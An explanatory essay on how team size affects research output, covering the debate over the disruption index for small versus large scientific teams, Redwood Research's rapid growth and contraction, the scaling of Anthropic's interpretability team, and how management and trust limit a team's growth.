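*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) applied the disruption index to about 42 million papers from 1954 to 2014, as well as to patents and GitHub projects. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2019. In the 2017 preprint, disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one member to fifty, dropping by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract attention.

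Small and large teams do different kinds of science, such as theory and particle accelerator experiments, which could explain the result even if team size has no effect. When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, and adjusted for the papers' content, nearly two-thirds of the effect remained. This makes it harder to attribute the result to different people choosing different fields, but a scientist may still choose a small team for one idea and a large team for another because the ideas differ.

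Wu and colleagues found an exception among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged support from large government funders. In this group, small teams were just as likely as large ones to develop their fields rather than disrupt them. The researchers suggest that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, or that a small team may feel bound to the plan it got money for.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli later reported that larger teams were slightly more disruptive after adjusting for reference-list length, citations and year. They counted only citations from the first five years after publication. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced this result with the same model and then varied the citation window. The advantage of large teams reversed with a window of around ten years, and small teams were more disruptive with windows of 20 and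 25 years.

Each window in that comparison used papers from a different publication year, so the difference in years might have caused the reversal. The three researchers therefore measured 676,831 papers from 2005 over both a short and a long window, and the sign still reversed. They argue that papers by small teams take longer to gather citations, so a short window makes large teams look better.

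In the same paper, they list 13 factors that the *Nature* study had already examined, including field, journal, author and topic, but not reference-list length. They adjust for it in their 2025 regressions, but this has not settled the dispute.

### The October 2026 exchange

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that long reference lists produced most of the small-team advantage. They point out that the papers behind Nobel Prizes had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades, although a few very large collaborations could raise that average.

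They analysed 47,134,871 papers with at least five references and one citation. Larger teams cited more works, and the average index fell steeply as reference lists grew, turning negative at about 11 references and levelling off near zero after about 30. As the worked example shows, a longer list can lower the index by giving later authors more chances to cite something on it, which moves papers from N_F to N_B. A longer list also adds papers to N_R, which pulls the index towards zero. Huang and Xie found the same pattern in randomised citation networks, where the links don't reflect real disruption.

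They randomly deleted references from papers with two or more authors until the reference lists were as short as those in solo-authored papers. Disruption then rose with team size for every citation window from two years to unlimited. If they are right, the length of the citation window was not the main problem.

Huang and Xie present the deletions as a diagnostic check rather than evidence of cause, and they acknowledge that deletion raises scores. In the worked example, deleting the second reference raises the score from −0.07 back to 0.10. This corrects the score if the reference was cited only out of politeness, but inflates it if F built on that work. Solo papers keep all their references, so deleting references that papers built on makes larger teams look more disruptive than they are.

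Huang and Xie also propose the One-Reference Disruption Index, or 1D, which leaves the lists intact, applies the formula to one reference at a time and averages the results. In the worked example, the first reference gives 0.10. Three of the ten papers that cite F also cite the second reference, and ten others cite it without F, which gives (7 − 3)/20 = 0.20. The average is 0.15, against −0.07 for the standard index. Both values describe the example accurately, because each reference is missing from most of the papers that cite F, but most of those papers cite at least one of the two.

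On 1D, average disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It rises with team size in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. Huang and Xie tested 1D and the standard index on 1,469 papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs, through Nobel Prizes and five other sources. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen breakthrough would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper (the AUC), which would be 0.5 by guessing. For 1D, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.98 in all six collections. For the standard index, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.79, and in two collections breakthroughs usually scored lower than ordinary papers.

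*Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) replies that this tests whether a measure can recognise important work, not whether it can tell disruptive work from developmental work. Its main example is a 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues, who created a Bose–Einstein condensate, an ultracold state of matter, from sodium atoms soon after another group had made one from rubidium. The sodium paper was part of the work behind the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics, but it extended the rubidium result rather than replacing it. The standard index gives it −0.55, while 1D gives it +0.61.

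They then looked at 511 Nobel-winning papers. The standard index classed 107 as developmental, and 106 of those had positive scores on 1D. They also found that ignoring the minus signs on the standard index raised its AUC for Nobel papers from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for 1D. So 1D does better in the prize test partly because the test doesn't measure how well an index distinguishes the two kinds of breakthrough.

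The scores are high because of how they are calculated. If N papers cite F, its score against a given reference is negative only when more than half of those papers also cite that reference, which is impossible if the reference has fewer than N/2 citations. For example, if F has 1,000 citations and a reference has 50, the score is at least 0.9, however closely F builds on the earlier work. The sodium paper scored −0.59 against the rubidium paper, but +0.89 and +0.96 against two much less cited papers on atom traps. An unweighted average counts all three scores equally.

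This suggests another weakness in the prize test. Prizewinning papers usually have many citations, so most of their references will fall below the N/2 threshold and raise 1D, whether or not the papers displaced anything. If citation counts alone could identify the prizewinners about as well, we would learn little about disruption from the test. Larger teams also get more citations on average, so the same effect could explain some of the rise in 1D with team size.

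Huang and Xie define a version of 1D that gives more weight to highly cited references, but their main results use the unweighted version. The weighted version might address part of the objection. Lin and colleagues give scores and approximate citation counts for four of the sodium paper's references. The simple average of those four scores is about +0.31, but weighting them by citations gives about −0.34, which would make the paper developmental again. The other eight references in the analysis could change that figure.

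Lin and colleagues also compared teams directly, using about 9.4 million journal articles from 1900 to 2015. Among papers with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40), multi-author papers were more likely than solo papers to be in the most developmental 5%. The difference was largest for teams of ten or more. They found that, for a given team size, 1D rises with the number of references, while the standard index shows no consistent trend.

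### What remains unresolved

Each side has found a real weakness in the other's measure. Huang and Xie give good reasons not to compare raw disruption scores between papers whose reference lists differ in length. Lin, Yang and Wu show that 1D almost never identifies a Nobel-winning paper as developmental, so a high 1D score is weak evidence that a paper displaced earlier work.

The comparison at fixed reference length is the best evidence in the exchange for the original view, because it addresses the main objection without deleting any references. But it covers only the most developmental papers. Large teams could write more of those and also more highly disruptive ones, so the result doesn't show that small teams are more disruptive. The 2025 regressions come closer to showing this, but Huang and Xie get the opposite sign when they delete references to equalise list lengths.

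The two sides also disagree on a factual question, whether the standard index falls as reference lists get longer. Lin and colleagues used only journal articles, while Huang and Xie used a much broader set of publications. It would help if each group ran its analysis on the other's sample, as Gut and Goldman did for the software studies. For now, neither "small teams disrupt" nor its opposite is a safe basis for deciding how large a research team should be.

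### Limits for alignment

The disruption studies of papers all measure team size by the number of authors. An alignment team of 40 might publish mostly papers with five authors, and its members would still spend time in meetings with the other 35 people. A paper with 30 authors might come from several teams that each contributed one experiment. Author counts are therefore a poor measure of coordination overhead inside an organisation. They also leave out work that never becomes a paper, such as internal tools or changes to how a company trains its models.

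Citations also accumulate slowly. If disruption scores take ten years or more to settle, as Lin and colleagues argued in 2025, a paper from 2023 won't have a reliable score until at least 2033. Much of the research on aligning large language models is too recent to measure this way.

Alignment research's publishing habits add to the problem. Wu and colleagues found their pattern in 90% of disciplines, but the consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. Their database of papers covered only journals. Alignment research belongs largely to computing, and some of it appears only in blog posts or on forums, which citation databases may miss.

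Both October papers are preprints, and outside experts may still find errors in them. Huang and Xie say their results do not estimate the effect of adding an author to a paper. An alignment team deciding whether to hire needs an estimate of the effect of adding a researcher to the team, and none of the citation studies provides one.

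## What happened when Redwood Research grew quickly?

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, once planned to double its technical staff every six months. It grew from about six people to about twenty in a year, then shrank until only two researchers remained. Most of the evidence comes from several of the people involved, who have since said publicly what they think went wrong. The rest is a critique by outsiders and some tax data. Nobody measured how Redwood's researchers spent their time, so we can identify possible causes but not how much each one mattered.

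### The plan to double every six months

Redwood began its alignment research in mid-2021 and had ten staff by October, including Nate Thomas as chief executive and Buck Shlegeris as chief technology officer. That month its leaders said in an online Q&A that they wanted to become a lab that did a lot of valuable alignment work that wouldn't happen elsewhere.

Someone asked Redwood to imagine that it was 2027 and it had spent hundreds of person-years of research time without being useful, and to explain what had happened. Redwood replied that it would more likely fail well before spending that much. It might prove bad at organising research projects, or be unable to hire some type of person it needed. Its projects might fail even if it ran them well. They might also succeed but be useless because Redwood had misunderstood the alignment problem, which it considered a big risk. In another answer,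 Redwood listed its likely bottlenecks over the next five years as trouble hiring people who could lead research, a shortage of good applied projects because the theory was undeveloped, and difficulty staying "functional and coordinated as it scales".

Redwood's leaders had thought about most of the problems they later reported, but they grew the organization anyway. Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined around the end of 2021 and became one of Redwood's main researchers, explain why in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026). Shlegeris recalls that funding was plentiful, talented people were entering the field, and it seemed naturally good to have more of them work on AI safety. Redwood also expected to become better than other groups at managing a large amount of this research. He now calls the growth target foolish.

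The plan to double every six months would have taken Redwood from six people to 24 by mid-2022 and 96 by mid-2023. Even if nobody left, half the staff would always have been there for less than six months, so Redwood would never have finished its ramp-up. The plan called for 300% growth a year, ten times Vyssotsky's ceiling for large software projects. The ceiling matters less for a team of six, which would exceed it by hiring two people in a year, but it would have mattered more with each doubling.

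### Research and training at the same time

In its first project, Redwood tried to stop a language model from describing injuries when it continued stories. In late 2021 the leaders decided the project had gone fairly well, which Shlegeris now thinks was premature. They split the organisation between this work and interpretability. He wishes they had assumed their first paper would be bad and started with a one-month project, so that they could go through the whole process once and learn from it. Instead, Redwood was hiring for two research directions before it had finished a project in either.

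Redwood's staff doubled by January 2022 and, counting interns, nearly doubled again over the next six months. Many of the roughly 20 people were part-time or temporary. Outside critics later gave a similar peak of 15 researchers, including people on work trials, or 20 with interns. Intellispect, which summarises the tax filings of American non-profits, gives a much higher figure for 2022, 38 employees, but this covers the whole organisation, which also ran Constellation, an office it shared with other groups.

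Redwood also ran a machine-learning bootcamp called MLAB. The first round ended in January 2022 with 28 participants, and Redwood planned a second that summer for about 40. Shlegeris thinks the bootcamp went well, because many participants, perhaps most, now work on AI safety, though some would have done so anyway. One of its aims was to help other organisations find researchers, so Redwood's staff took on the extra work of preparing and teaching a course that partly benefited others.

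The second programme, REMIX, was more closely tied to Redwood's research. *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) announced that Redwood wanted a larger group to apply its interpretability methods in parallel. Redwood expected 30 to 50 participants, most of them in December and January, who would by default work on projects directed by its staff. It was betting that interpretability now had a method that many people could apply.

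By then the leaders were already losing confidence. REMIX participants were to use causal scrubbing, a procedure Redwood had developed for testing how well an explanation accounts for a model's behaviour. When Redwood applied it to explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, the scores were unimpressive. Greenblatt says the leaders had become much more pessimistic about interpretability even before REMIX started. Shlegeris remembers that during a week's break in about December 2022, he walked around the empty classroom and wondered whether this work deserved so much of their effort. Redwood had just brought in dozens of people to carry out its plans, which made them harder to change than they would have been for a team of five.

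### The critique of March 2023

In March 2023 a group of outside critics, writing under a pseudonym, published a long assessment of Redwood after showing Redwood a draft. They put its funding at just over $21 million, nearly all of it from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. About a third went to Constellation, leaving $14 million for Redwood's own work. The critics found the research underwhelming for that amount. Conferences had accepted two papers. Much of the other work was unpublished, and the critics thought it was generally weaker. They thought Redwood's best paper was no more impressive than one mainly by two independent researchers or another by two PhD students.

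The critics blamed much of this on a lack of senior machine-learning researchers. The most experienced staff member had spent four years at OpenAI, which they compared to having just finished a PhD. They thought more experienced people would have tested the research plans before Redwood hired for them. Instead, they said, the agenda had changed direction at least twice, and each time several people lost their jobs. They credited Redwood with being willing to drop work that wasn't succeeding. In a later comment, they estimated that 25% to 30% of its spending had gone to expanding projects, including REMIX, before it had an agenda it was confident in. They also said many REMIX projects failed because participants got too little mentoring.

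The critics made more serious claims about how Redwood treated its staff. People had told them about burnout, dismissals with little warning and work trials that lasted up to four months. Readers can't check these claims because they came from confidential conversations. The critics also thought Redwood's leaders didn't treat work culture as a priority, and Redwood told them privately that it disagreed.

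Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, objected to how the critics judged its output. He argued that any ambitious research programme would look bad by their method, especially early on, because failures always seem predictable afterwards. He did think Redwood had made a mistake in its first project by pursuing two ambitious goals at once.

The comparison is also weak evidence about team size, because the critics measured output mainly against money. They noted that Redwood's salaries were two to three times those of academic labs, and a group that pays that much can produce much less per dollar without producing less per person. They conceded that Redwood compared better with a Berkeley research centre by headcount than by funding.

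### Thomas's reply

Thomas accepted much of the critique. He agreed that Redwood was producing too little research and attributed much of this to its organisational shape and weak management practices. He thought the most important error so far was "trying to scale up too quickly", which he said had led to other organisational mistakes and put stress on managers who were still fairly inexperienced. He felt bad that some employees had had an unexpectedly poor experience, and he expected a smaller staff to get better management and more chances to develop.

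He also said Redwood had grown too soon. It didn't have a very clear idea of the kind of research output it wanted, so it didn't have a tested organisation that could reliably produce it. He called the mistake an unforced error because Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra had each warned him several times. Karnofsky sat on Redwood's board and helped lead Open Philanthropy, where Cotra also worked.

At the time, Thomas had worried more about growing too slowly. The whole field was confusing, and he thought that if Redwood waited for unrealistic clarity before growing, it might learn more slowly and deny people the chance to contribute. By 2023 he had decided this was wrong. His original argument has some basis, since people often clarify a research question by working on it. But it only justifies having enough people to explore the question, and Redwood had hired far more.

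Thomas rejected other parts of the critique. He considered causal scrubbing Redwood's most significant output, well ahead of the paper the critics had praised. He also denied that Redwood had started its first project without understanding the field. He said it had reviewed the literature and consulted experts, but had made different mistakes. In a separate comment, he said that most of Redwood's expected value came from futures in which it got more research out of each dollar than it had so far.

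### Down to two researchers, then up to twelve

Redwood kept shrinking after this exchange. The counts below come from different people and don't all include the same kinds of staff.

| Date | Size | Who gave the count |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 6 or 7 staff | Shlegeris and Greenblatt |
| October 2021 | 10 staff | Redwood's leaders |
| Mid-2022 | About 20, including interns | Shlegeris and Greenblatt |
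| March 2023 | 10 researchers, including work trials | Outside critics |
| Late 2023 | 4 full-time staff | Shlegeris and Greenblatt |
| Low point | 2 researchers | Shlegeris and Greenblatt |
| About August 2025 | 12 full-time staff | Shlegeris and Greenblatt |

Spending also fell, from $12.8 million in 2022, according to Intellispect, to $2.92 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, another summary of tax filings. Some of the drop may be due to changes in who paid for the office. But even if a third of the 2022 spending went to Constellation, matching its share of the funding, the rest was nearly three times what Redwood spent in 2024.

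Redwood shrank to two people without its leaders planning it. Temporary staff finished their contracts. Others left when Redwood lost faith in interpretability or gave up its first project, and Shlegeris says these departures often happened partly because the person wanted to go and partly because he wanted them to. Greenblatt, who gained more say in 2023, was more opposed to a large staff than Shlegeris. Later that year the leaders also considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies, so they hired less. When employees asked how secure their jobs were, the honest answer was that they weren't secure at all.

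Redwood has since grown again, more slowly. When Shlegeris and Greenblatt recorded their conversation, it had 12 full-time employees, plus interns and visiting fellows, and planned to add more people over the next six months. Shlegeris said he found it hard to draw general lessons from Redwood's history, but he suggested working out what you want to do, and what you want to be good at, before hiring many people.

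### Inexperience, direction or communication?

Thomas's account points most directly to inexperienced management and an unsettled research direction. He doesn't mention time lost to meetings or to waiting for colleagues, although a poor "organizational shape" could have caused both.

Shlegeris gave some support to the management explanation. Redwood came fairly close to hiring Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, two safety researchers who instead chose Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He thought that with either of them, having more staff would have worked "wildly better". If he is right, Redwood could have used a larger team under different leaders. Greenblatt was less sure. He pointed out that Perez knew less in 2022 than he does now, and would have needed strong opinions about what Redwood should do.

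The evidence about direction is at least as strong. Greenblatt describes a 2023 project that several people joined but that didn't make good use of them, perhaps because confusion about the underlying concepts held it up. When a project is stuck this way, extra researchers have little useful to do even if communication takes no time or effort, like the people in Soares's example who must wait for the serial work to finish.

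Shlegeris and Greenblatt are also harsher than Thomas about Redwood's choice of research. They now think Redwood probably shouldn't have worked on interpretability, and Greenblatt attributes many of its mistakes to their not being very good researchers at the time. Growth increased the staff time lost to these mistakes, though it didn't cause them. A few months on the wrong project takes more than three times as much staff time for a team of twenty as for a team of six.

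In the clearest account of communication costs, Greenblatt says many projects are late because they have too many people, who hand out tasks to save time and then wait for each other. He contrasts this with a paper from late 2023, which took an average of two or three people about four months. He says it went quickly because he took responsibility for nearly everything. Shlegeris disagreed in part, saying that working in parallel had also saved time, since he had built one of the experimental setups while Greenblatt worked on another. He also thought they had been lucky to find a problem that was easy to study.

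A follow-up took 16 or 17 months. Greenblatt thought people joining and leaving had made it inefficient, while Shlegeris mainly blamed divided attention and inexperience. For part of that time only one person worked on it full-time, so it is a poor example of a team that grew too large. Both projects came after Redwood had shrunk, so neither shows how much time its 20 people spent coordinating in 2022. If each of them had needed to keep in touch with all the others, the number of links would have risen from 15 among the original six to 190. But Redwood had split its research in two, and some of the 20 were short-term interns, so the true number was probably much lower.

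These causes can also produce one another. Each change of direction has to be explained to everyone, and an inexperienced manager may leave people waiting for decisions. But the causes suggest different remedies. An organisation short of good managers should find some before it hires researchers, while one that hasn't chosen what to work on gains little from better managers.

Redwood's second expansion is a partial test of whether headcount caused its trouble in 2022, because Shlegeris and Greenblatt now have more experience and a clearer idea of the research they want. If Redwood works well at 15 or 20 people, the earlier trouble probably had more to do with management and direction than with headcount. Communication overhead would become a more plausible explanation if projects start to stall again at that size.

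## How did Anthropic's interpretability team change as it grew?

Anthropic's interpretability team also grew quickly, from probably seven people or fewer at the start of 2023 to 18 in June 2024, and it was still hiring in 2026. Redwood's leaders publicly explained what had gone wrong there, but Anthropic's team doesn't seem to have published a similar account of its growth. The evidence is mostly job advertisements and research updates, plus one team member's comment on a forum. These sources give a fair idea of how the team organised itself and what it thought it lacked. But companies write job advertisements to attract applicants, and nobody has published measurements of how much time the team spent coordinating.

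### From toy models to Claude 3 Sonnet

The team's early papers needed little engineering. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) gives as examples a 2021 mathematical framework for transformers and a 2022 study of superposition. Superposition is the idea that a neural network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts.

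In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. They applied it to a one-layer transformer and found many features that matched something a person could name, such as Arabic script.

A major worry at the time was that the method wouldn't work on large models, so scaling it up became one of the team's priorities. Within eight months, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images.

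In its 2024 job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic told applicants that superposition had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge". If so, the team's main problem had become more like the projects Brooks wrote about, with a known goal and a method that more people could help carry out. This was only partly true, because Templeton and colleagues still had no rigorous way to check whether their features captured what the model was computing, and adding engineers to train a bigger autoencoder would not give them one.

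The author lists of the two papers don't reflect the team's growth. The one-layer paper has 24 authors and the Claude paper has 26, with 12 people on both. The team had only 18 members in June 2024, so at least eight of the 26 people on the Claude paper weren't on the team then.

### Dividing the work

In January 2024, Chris Olah, the team's research lead, and four colleagues set out its priorities in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes. They wrote that growth had given the team "more bandwidth to focus on a wider range of directions", and that the team planned to concentrate on three areas over the coming months. The team was using at least some of its new capacity to study more questions rather than to finish one sooner. Soares's argument applies less to this kind of growth, because researchers who pursue separate questions don't need to stack.

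The same people still worked on many of these questions. Nine authors wrote the seven research notes in the January update, with Adam Jermyn contributing to six and Olah to five. Someone who works on that many topics can carry findings between them without a meeting, but this gets harder as the number of topics grows.

Olah and Jermyn wrote in the April 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that the team by then had three main groups, for dictionary learning, attention and circuits. Dictionary learning is a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Attention is the mechanism that moves information between words in a transformer, and circuits are sets of connected parts that carry out a computation. Jermyn contributed to only two of the seven research notes in April, while the same four people worked on both notes about training autoencoders. This looks like specialisation,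 although the bylines on a few short notes are weak evidence of how people spent their time.

Olah and Jermyn also announced an experimental working group that would belong to both the Interpretability and Pretraining teams. Some standard parts of a transformer make it harder to analyse, and the Interpretability team had spent years trying to get rid of one. The group would look for designs that avoid such problems, which might save a lot of interpretability work later but needed the cooperation of the people who train the models. Its members could settle questions between the two teams directly, but would have to keep up with the work of both.

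The team had 17 people by then and estimated that its field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. It had hired ten people in 2023 and continued hiring in 2024. If nobody left, it had at most seven members at the start of 2023 and grew by more than 140% that year. That is nearly five times Vyssotsky's ceiling, though he had much larger projects in mind. Growing from seven members to 17 raises the number of possible links between them from 21 to 136.

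### Pairing technical leads with managers

The team expected to run short of managers next. In the April update, it called manager the most important role it was hiring for and said its growth was "likely to be bottlenecked on management capacity". A team member quoted this passage in a comment on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), a report based on 31 interviews by the training programme MATS, to dispute its finding that safety teams at large AI companies mainly needed people to run experiments. The job had been hard to fill because the team wanted someone who had worked in a research or engineering environment, enjoyed managing people and projects, and was enthusiastic about its research.

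Other organisations seem to reach this point at a similar size. According to the MATS interviews, safety organisations developed a strong need for people managers and project managers as they approached about 20 full-time staff.

Anthropic's April 2024 job advertisement *Team Manager, Interpretability* says that each of the team's three sub-teams needed leadership in research, engineering, project management and people management. Anthropic thought this was too much for one person to sustain in a larger team, so it preferred to pair a technical lead with a team manager. By default, the lead would set the research direction, the manager would handle project planning, careers, performance and hiring, and the two would set priorities together. The manager would also improve routines such as research and code reviews, and report results to other teams. Anthropic added that other ways of splitting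 the work had also succeeded.

Much of the manager's job is coordination overhead. In a team of six, a research lead can perhaps interview candidates and plan projects between experiments, but may not have time to do so in a team that hires ten people a year. The pairing moves this work to someone the team doesn't rely on for research. It also requires new coordination, because the lead and the manager have to agree, and a researcher who wants to change projects may have to persuade both of them. The arrangement saves time overall if it frees more of the lead's time than these conversations take up, and Anthropic hasn't reported whether it does.

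Another version of the advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability*, sought managers for two of the three sub-teams. In June 2024, when the team had 18 members, Anthropic was looking for two managers and at least five senior engineers. Filling those seven posts would have increased the team by nearly 40%. Its members already worked in San Francisco, Boston, New York, Seattle and London. Judging by the studies of research projects that span several universities, this probably made coordination harder.

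### How a better shuffle helped everyone

The June post, an appeal to engineers, describes two of the problems the team had solved. The first was shuffling data. A sparse autoencoder learns from records of another model's internal activity, and if the records aren't in random order, the autoencoder picks up patterns that come only from the order. At first the data fit on a single graphics processor and was trivial to shuffle. By the time of the one-layer paper, the team had 100 billion records, which took up 100 terabytes.

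The team's first method for shuffling larger datasets was quick to write, but it took hours to run, and eventually days. It split the shuffle among many jobs, each of which had to read the entire dataset to pick out its share.

Engineers then extended a method they had found in a blog post. Suppose 100 people have to shuffle 10,000 cards, and each can hold only 100. With the old method, each person looks through all 10,000 cards for the 100 on their list, for a total of a million looks. With the new one, each person takes 100 cards, shuffles them and deals one onto each of 100 piles. One person then shuffles each pile, which now has 100 cards, and the piles are combined into the full deck. People handle each card twice, for a total of 20,000 handlings. If the deck is too big for this, they can repeat the dealing step within each pile, and each extra round multiplies the number of cards they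 can shuffle by 100.

Anthropic says the team hasn't thought about shuffling since it made this change. The problem wasn't new, and the company admits that faster solutions exist. But it was a good task for an additional engineer because everyone could agree beforehand on what counted as finished. The engineer didn't need to know what the features would mean or follow every change in the research plan.

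In the invented model of a growing team, each link takes 5% of both people's time. An engineer who joins a team of 18 and keeps in touch with everyone therefore uses up 1.8 people's worth of time, more than one new person can contribute. An engineer who keeps in touch with only three colleagues uses up 0.3. If that engineer then builds a tool that saves each of the other 18 people an hour in a 40-hour week, the team gains another 0.45 of a person's time. This gain rises with the size of the team, unlike most effects of growth in the model.

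The second problem was similar. Researchers work out what a feature means by looking at the text that activates it, so the team had to search a dataset of 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) for examples for millions of features. It split the search among many jobs and combined their results. The team also needed the model's activity on the words around each example. Because the examples were scattered across the dataset, engineers added a step that collected the activity for each group of features in one file.

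The team member who commented on the MATS report wrote that the Claude paper would have been "completely, 100% impossible without research engineers". Anthropic hasn't said how long the new shuffle took to build, how much time it saved or whether a recent hire built it, so the example illustrates why engineers can help but is weaker evidence of how much they did.

### Building only for ideas that work

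Because many research ideas fail, Anthropic says it invests heavily in infrastructure only after an idea has shown some success. Until then, people switch between research and engineering, improving the existing system just enough to run the next experiment. The slow shuffle resulted from this approach. The team could have written a version that handled far more data, but chose one it could finish quickly.

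Two examples from the January update suggest how much work this saved. The team began dictionary learning with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, which it expected to be easier to understand than language models. They were harder than expected, and the team eventually switched to language models. Elaborate infrastructure for the digit networks would probably have been wasted. In the same update, Jermyn and Templeton recommended "ghost grads", a technique for reviving features that had stopped activating, although it roughly doubled the computation an autoencoder needed. By April the team had dropped it, because other improvements had left fewer than 1% of features inactive.

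An engineer hired in January to make ghost grads run faster would have lost that project within three months, and a researcher who had just learned the January training method would have had to learn a new one. Such repeated ramp-up can make exploratory teams hard to enlarge. Good management would not have prevented it here, because the team changed its method after finding a better one.

Hiring engineers too early means paying them to build tools for ideas that fail, but hiring them too late leaves researchers waiting for data. By the time of the one-layer paper, shuffling had become "a major headache" that the people running experiments had to put up with. Anthropic seems to have been closer to hiring too late in mid-2024, when it expected engineering to be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability.

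### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In the April 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Sam Zimmerman explained that newcomers had different things to learn depending on their background. Engineers often needed to study machine learning and get used to the challenges of basic science. Academics tended to have less experience with large codebases and "fast-paced team-driven research". Zimmerman suggested ways to learn these skills before applying, such as contributing to open-source software. Applicants who follow this advice do part of their ramp-up before they join, without taking up the team's time. They would still have to learn the team's own code and current plans, and Zimmerman didn't estimate how long that takes.

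The team was advertising for managers in June 2025, when Anthropic's *Research Manager* appeared on a job board. By January 2026 it had no manager posts open, according to Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, but it was "actively growing" its staff of engineers and scientists. Anthropic was telling applicants the same thing in April 2026. It hasn't explained why there were no manager openings. The team may have hired or promoted enough managers for the time being, reorganised so that it needed fewer, or decided to have each manager supervise more people.

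Anthropic still paired research leads with managers in 2026, but the manager's job had become more technical. In 2024 the manager was not mainly responsible for research direction, and a year of technical experience was helpful but not required. In the 2026 listing, Anthropic asked for a background in machine learning or a related field and expected the manager to work with the research lead on direction as well as planning and hiring. The lead is an "individual contributor", someone whose main job is research rather than managing people.

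One of the MATS report's contributors had predicted the opposite. Replying to the team member's comment, they expected Anthropic to relax its requirements if the shortage of managers became severe. Either the shortage never became that severe, or the team found that managers needed technical knowledge to take enough work off the lead.

The team's current size is unclear, and Anthropic's team page gives no headcount. Anthropic says the team is moving from mapping models' internal mechanisms towards using its methods to understand how real models behave. The three sub-teams that existed in 2024 may have changed along with the research.

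In these advertisements and updates, no member says the team slowed down as it grew. This is only weak evidence that it didn't, because people are unlikely to mention such a problem on a recruiting page, and even the warning about management capacity gave managers a reason to apply. Someone may have said more in an interview or podcast.

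## Why do management and trust limit growth?

Anthropic's interpretability team warned in 2024 that a shortage of managers could hold back its growth, and Redwood's chief executive blamed much of its trouble on weak management. Ben Kuhn, who manages other managers at Anthropic, offered an explanation of why capable researchers need so much managing in a 2024 memo to colleagues. A fast-growing team is full of people whose judgement their colleagues haven't tested yet, so somebody needs to check their work.

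The memo is one manager's account. The training programme MATS has asked a wider range of organisations whom they need to hire, and a few organisations have publicly described what slowed them down. None of these sources measures how much time supervision takes.

### The cost of an untested colleague

Kuhn's idea of trust is narrower than liking or respecting someone, and applies to a particular kind of work. At one point he didn't fully trust two of his own managers to plan their teams' work, because they had joined about a week earlier and barely had working laptops. Two months later they were doing very well. He also hadn't seen most of the people who reported to him deal with a struggling team member, so he didn't assume they could do it without support.

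A researcher whose manager knows a lot about which experiments matter will try to predict what the manager would choose, to avoid asking every time. Kuhn calls this building a "simulator" of the manager. It saves time only if the researcher predicts the manager's choices well and the manager has verified this. Even a new hire with excellent judgement therefore needs supervision, because nobody else knows yet how good that judgement is.

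In the meantime, the manager and the researcher both do extra work. The manager reviews designs more carefully, asks for more thorough plans and keeps checking whether the work is going in the right direction. The researcher spends time making the work easy to inspect. One manager can easily supervise one person this closely, but Kuhn says it takes much more effort when, for example, five senior managers each need to examine a product decision in depth.

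An example with invented numbers shows how much time approval can add to a decision. A researcher needs two hours to choose the next experiment. If other people must approve the choice, the researcher spends an hour writing up the plan, each approver spends an hour reading it, and they all meet for half an hour. Each approver has a 20% chance of sending the plan back. If any of them does, everyone goes through another round.

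| Approvers | Hours per round | Chance of passing a round | Expected total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none needed | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 80% | 5.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 51% | 13.7 |
| 5 | 9 | 33% | 29.5 |

Going from one approver to five makes a decision take about five times as many hours of work, because more people read each version and they reject more versions. Some of that extra work may be worthwhile. If a bad choice would tie up the team for a month, 30 hours of review is justified, and Kuhn stresses that it is often reasonable not to trust someone yet.

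### Why fast growth makes it worse

Kuhn says that on most teams, people come to trust each other as they gain experience of each other. But in a team that grows very fast, most colleagues won't fully trust each other at any given time unless the team's leaders work hard to build trust.

A team with plenty of experienced people can still be full of untested working relationships. If ten people who know each other well hire ten more, only half the team is new, but 145 of the 190 possible pairs, or 76%, include a newcomer. At Vyssotsky's ceiling of 30% growth a year, ten people hire three, and 42% of the pairs include a newcomer. These percentages overstate the problem, since many of the pairs will never need to work together.

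The burden Kuhn describes partly resembles both ramp-up and communication overhead. Like ramp-up, it fades for any given pair of people, but it can continue after a newcomer has learned the code and started producing work. Each round of hiring creates more of it.

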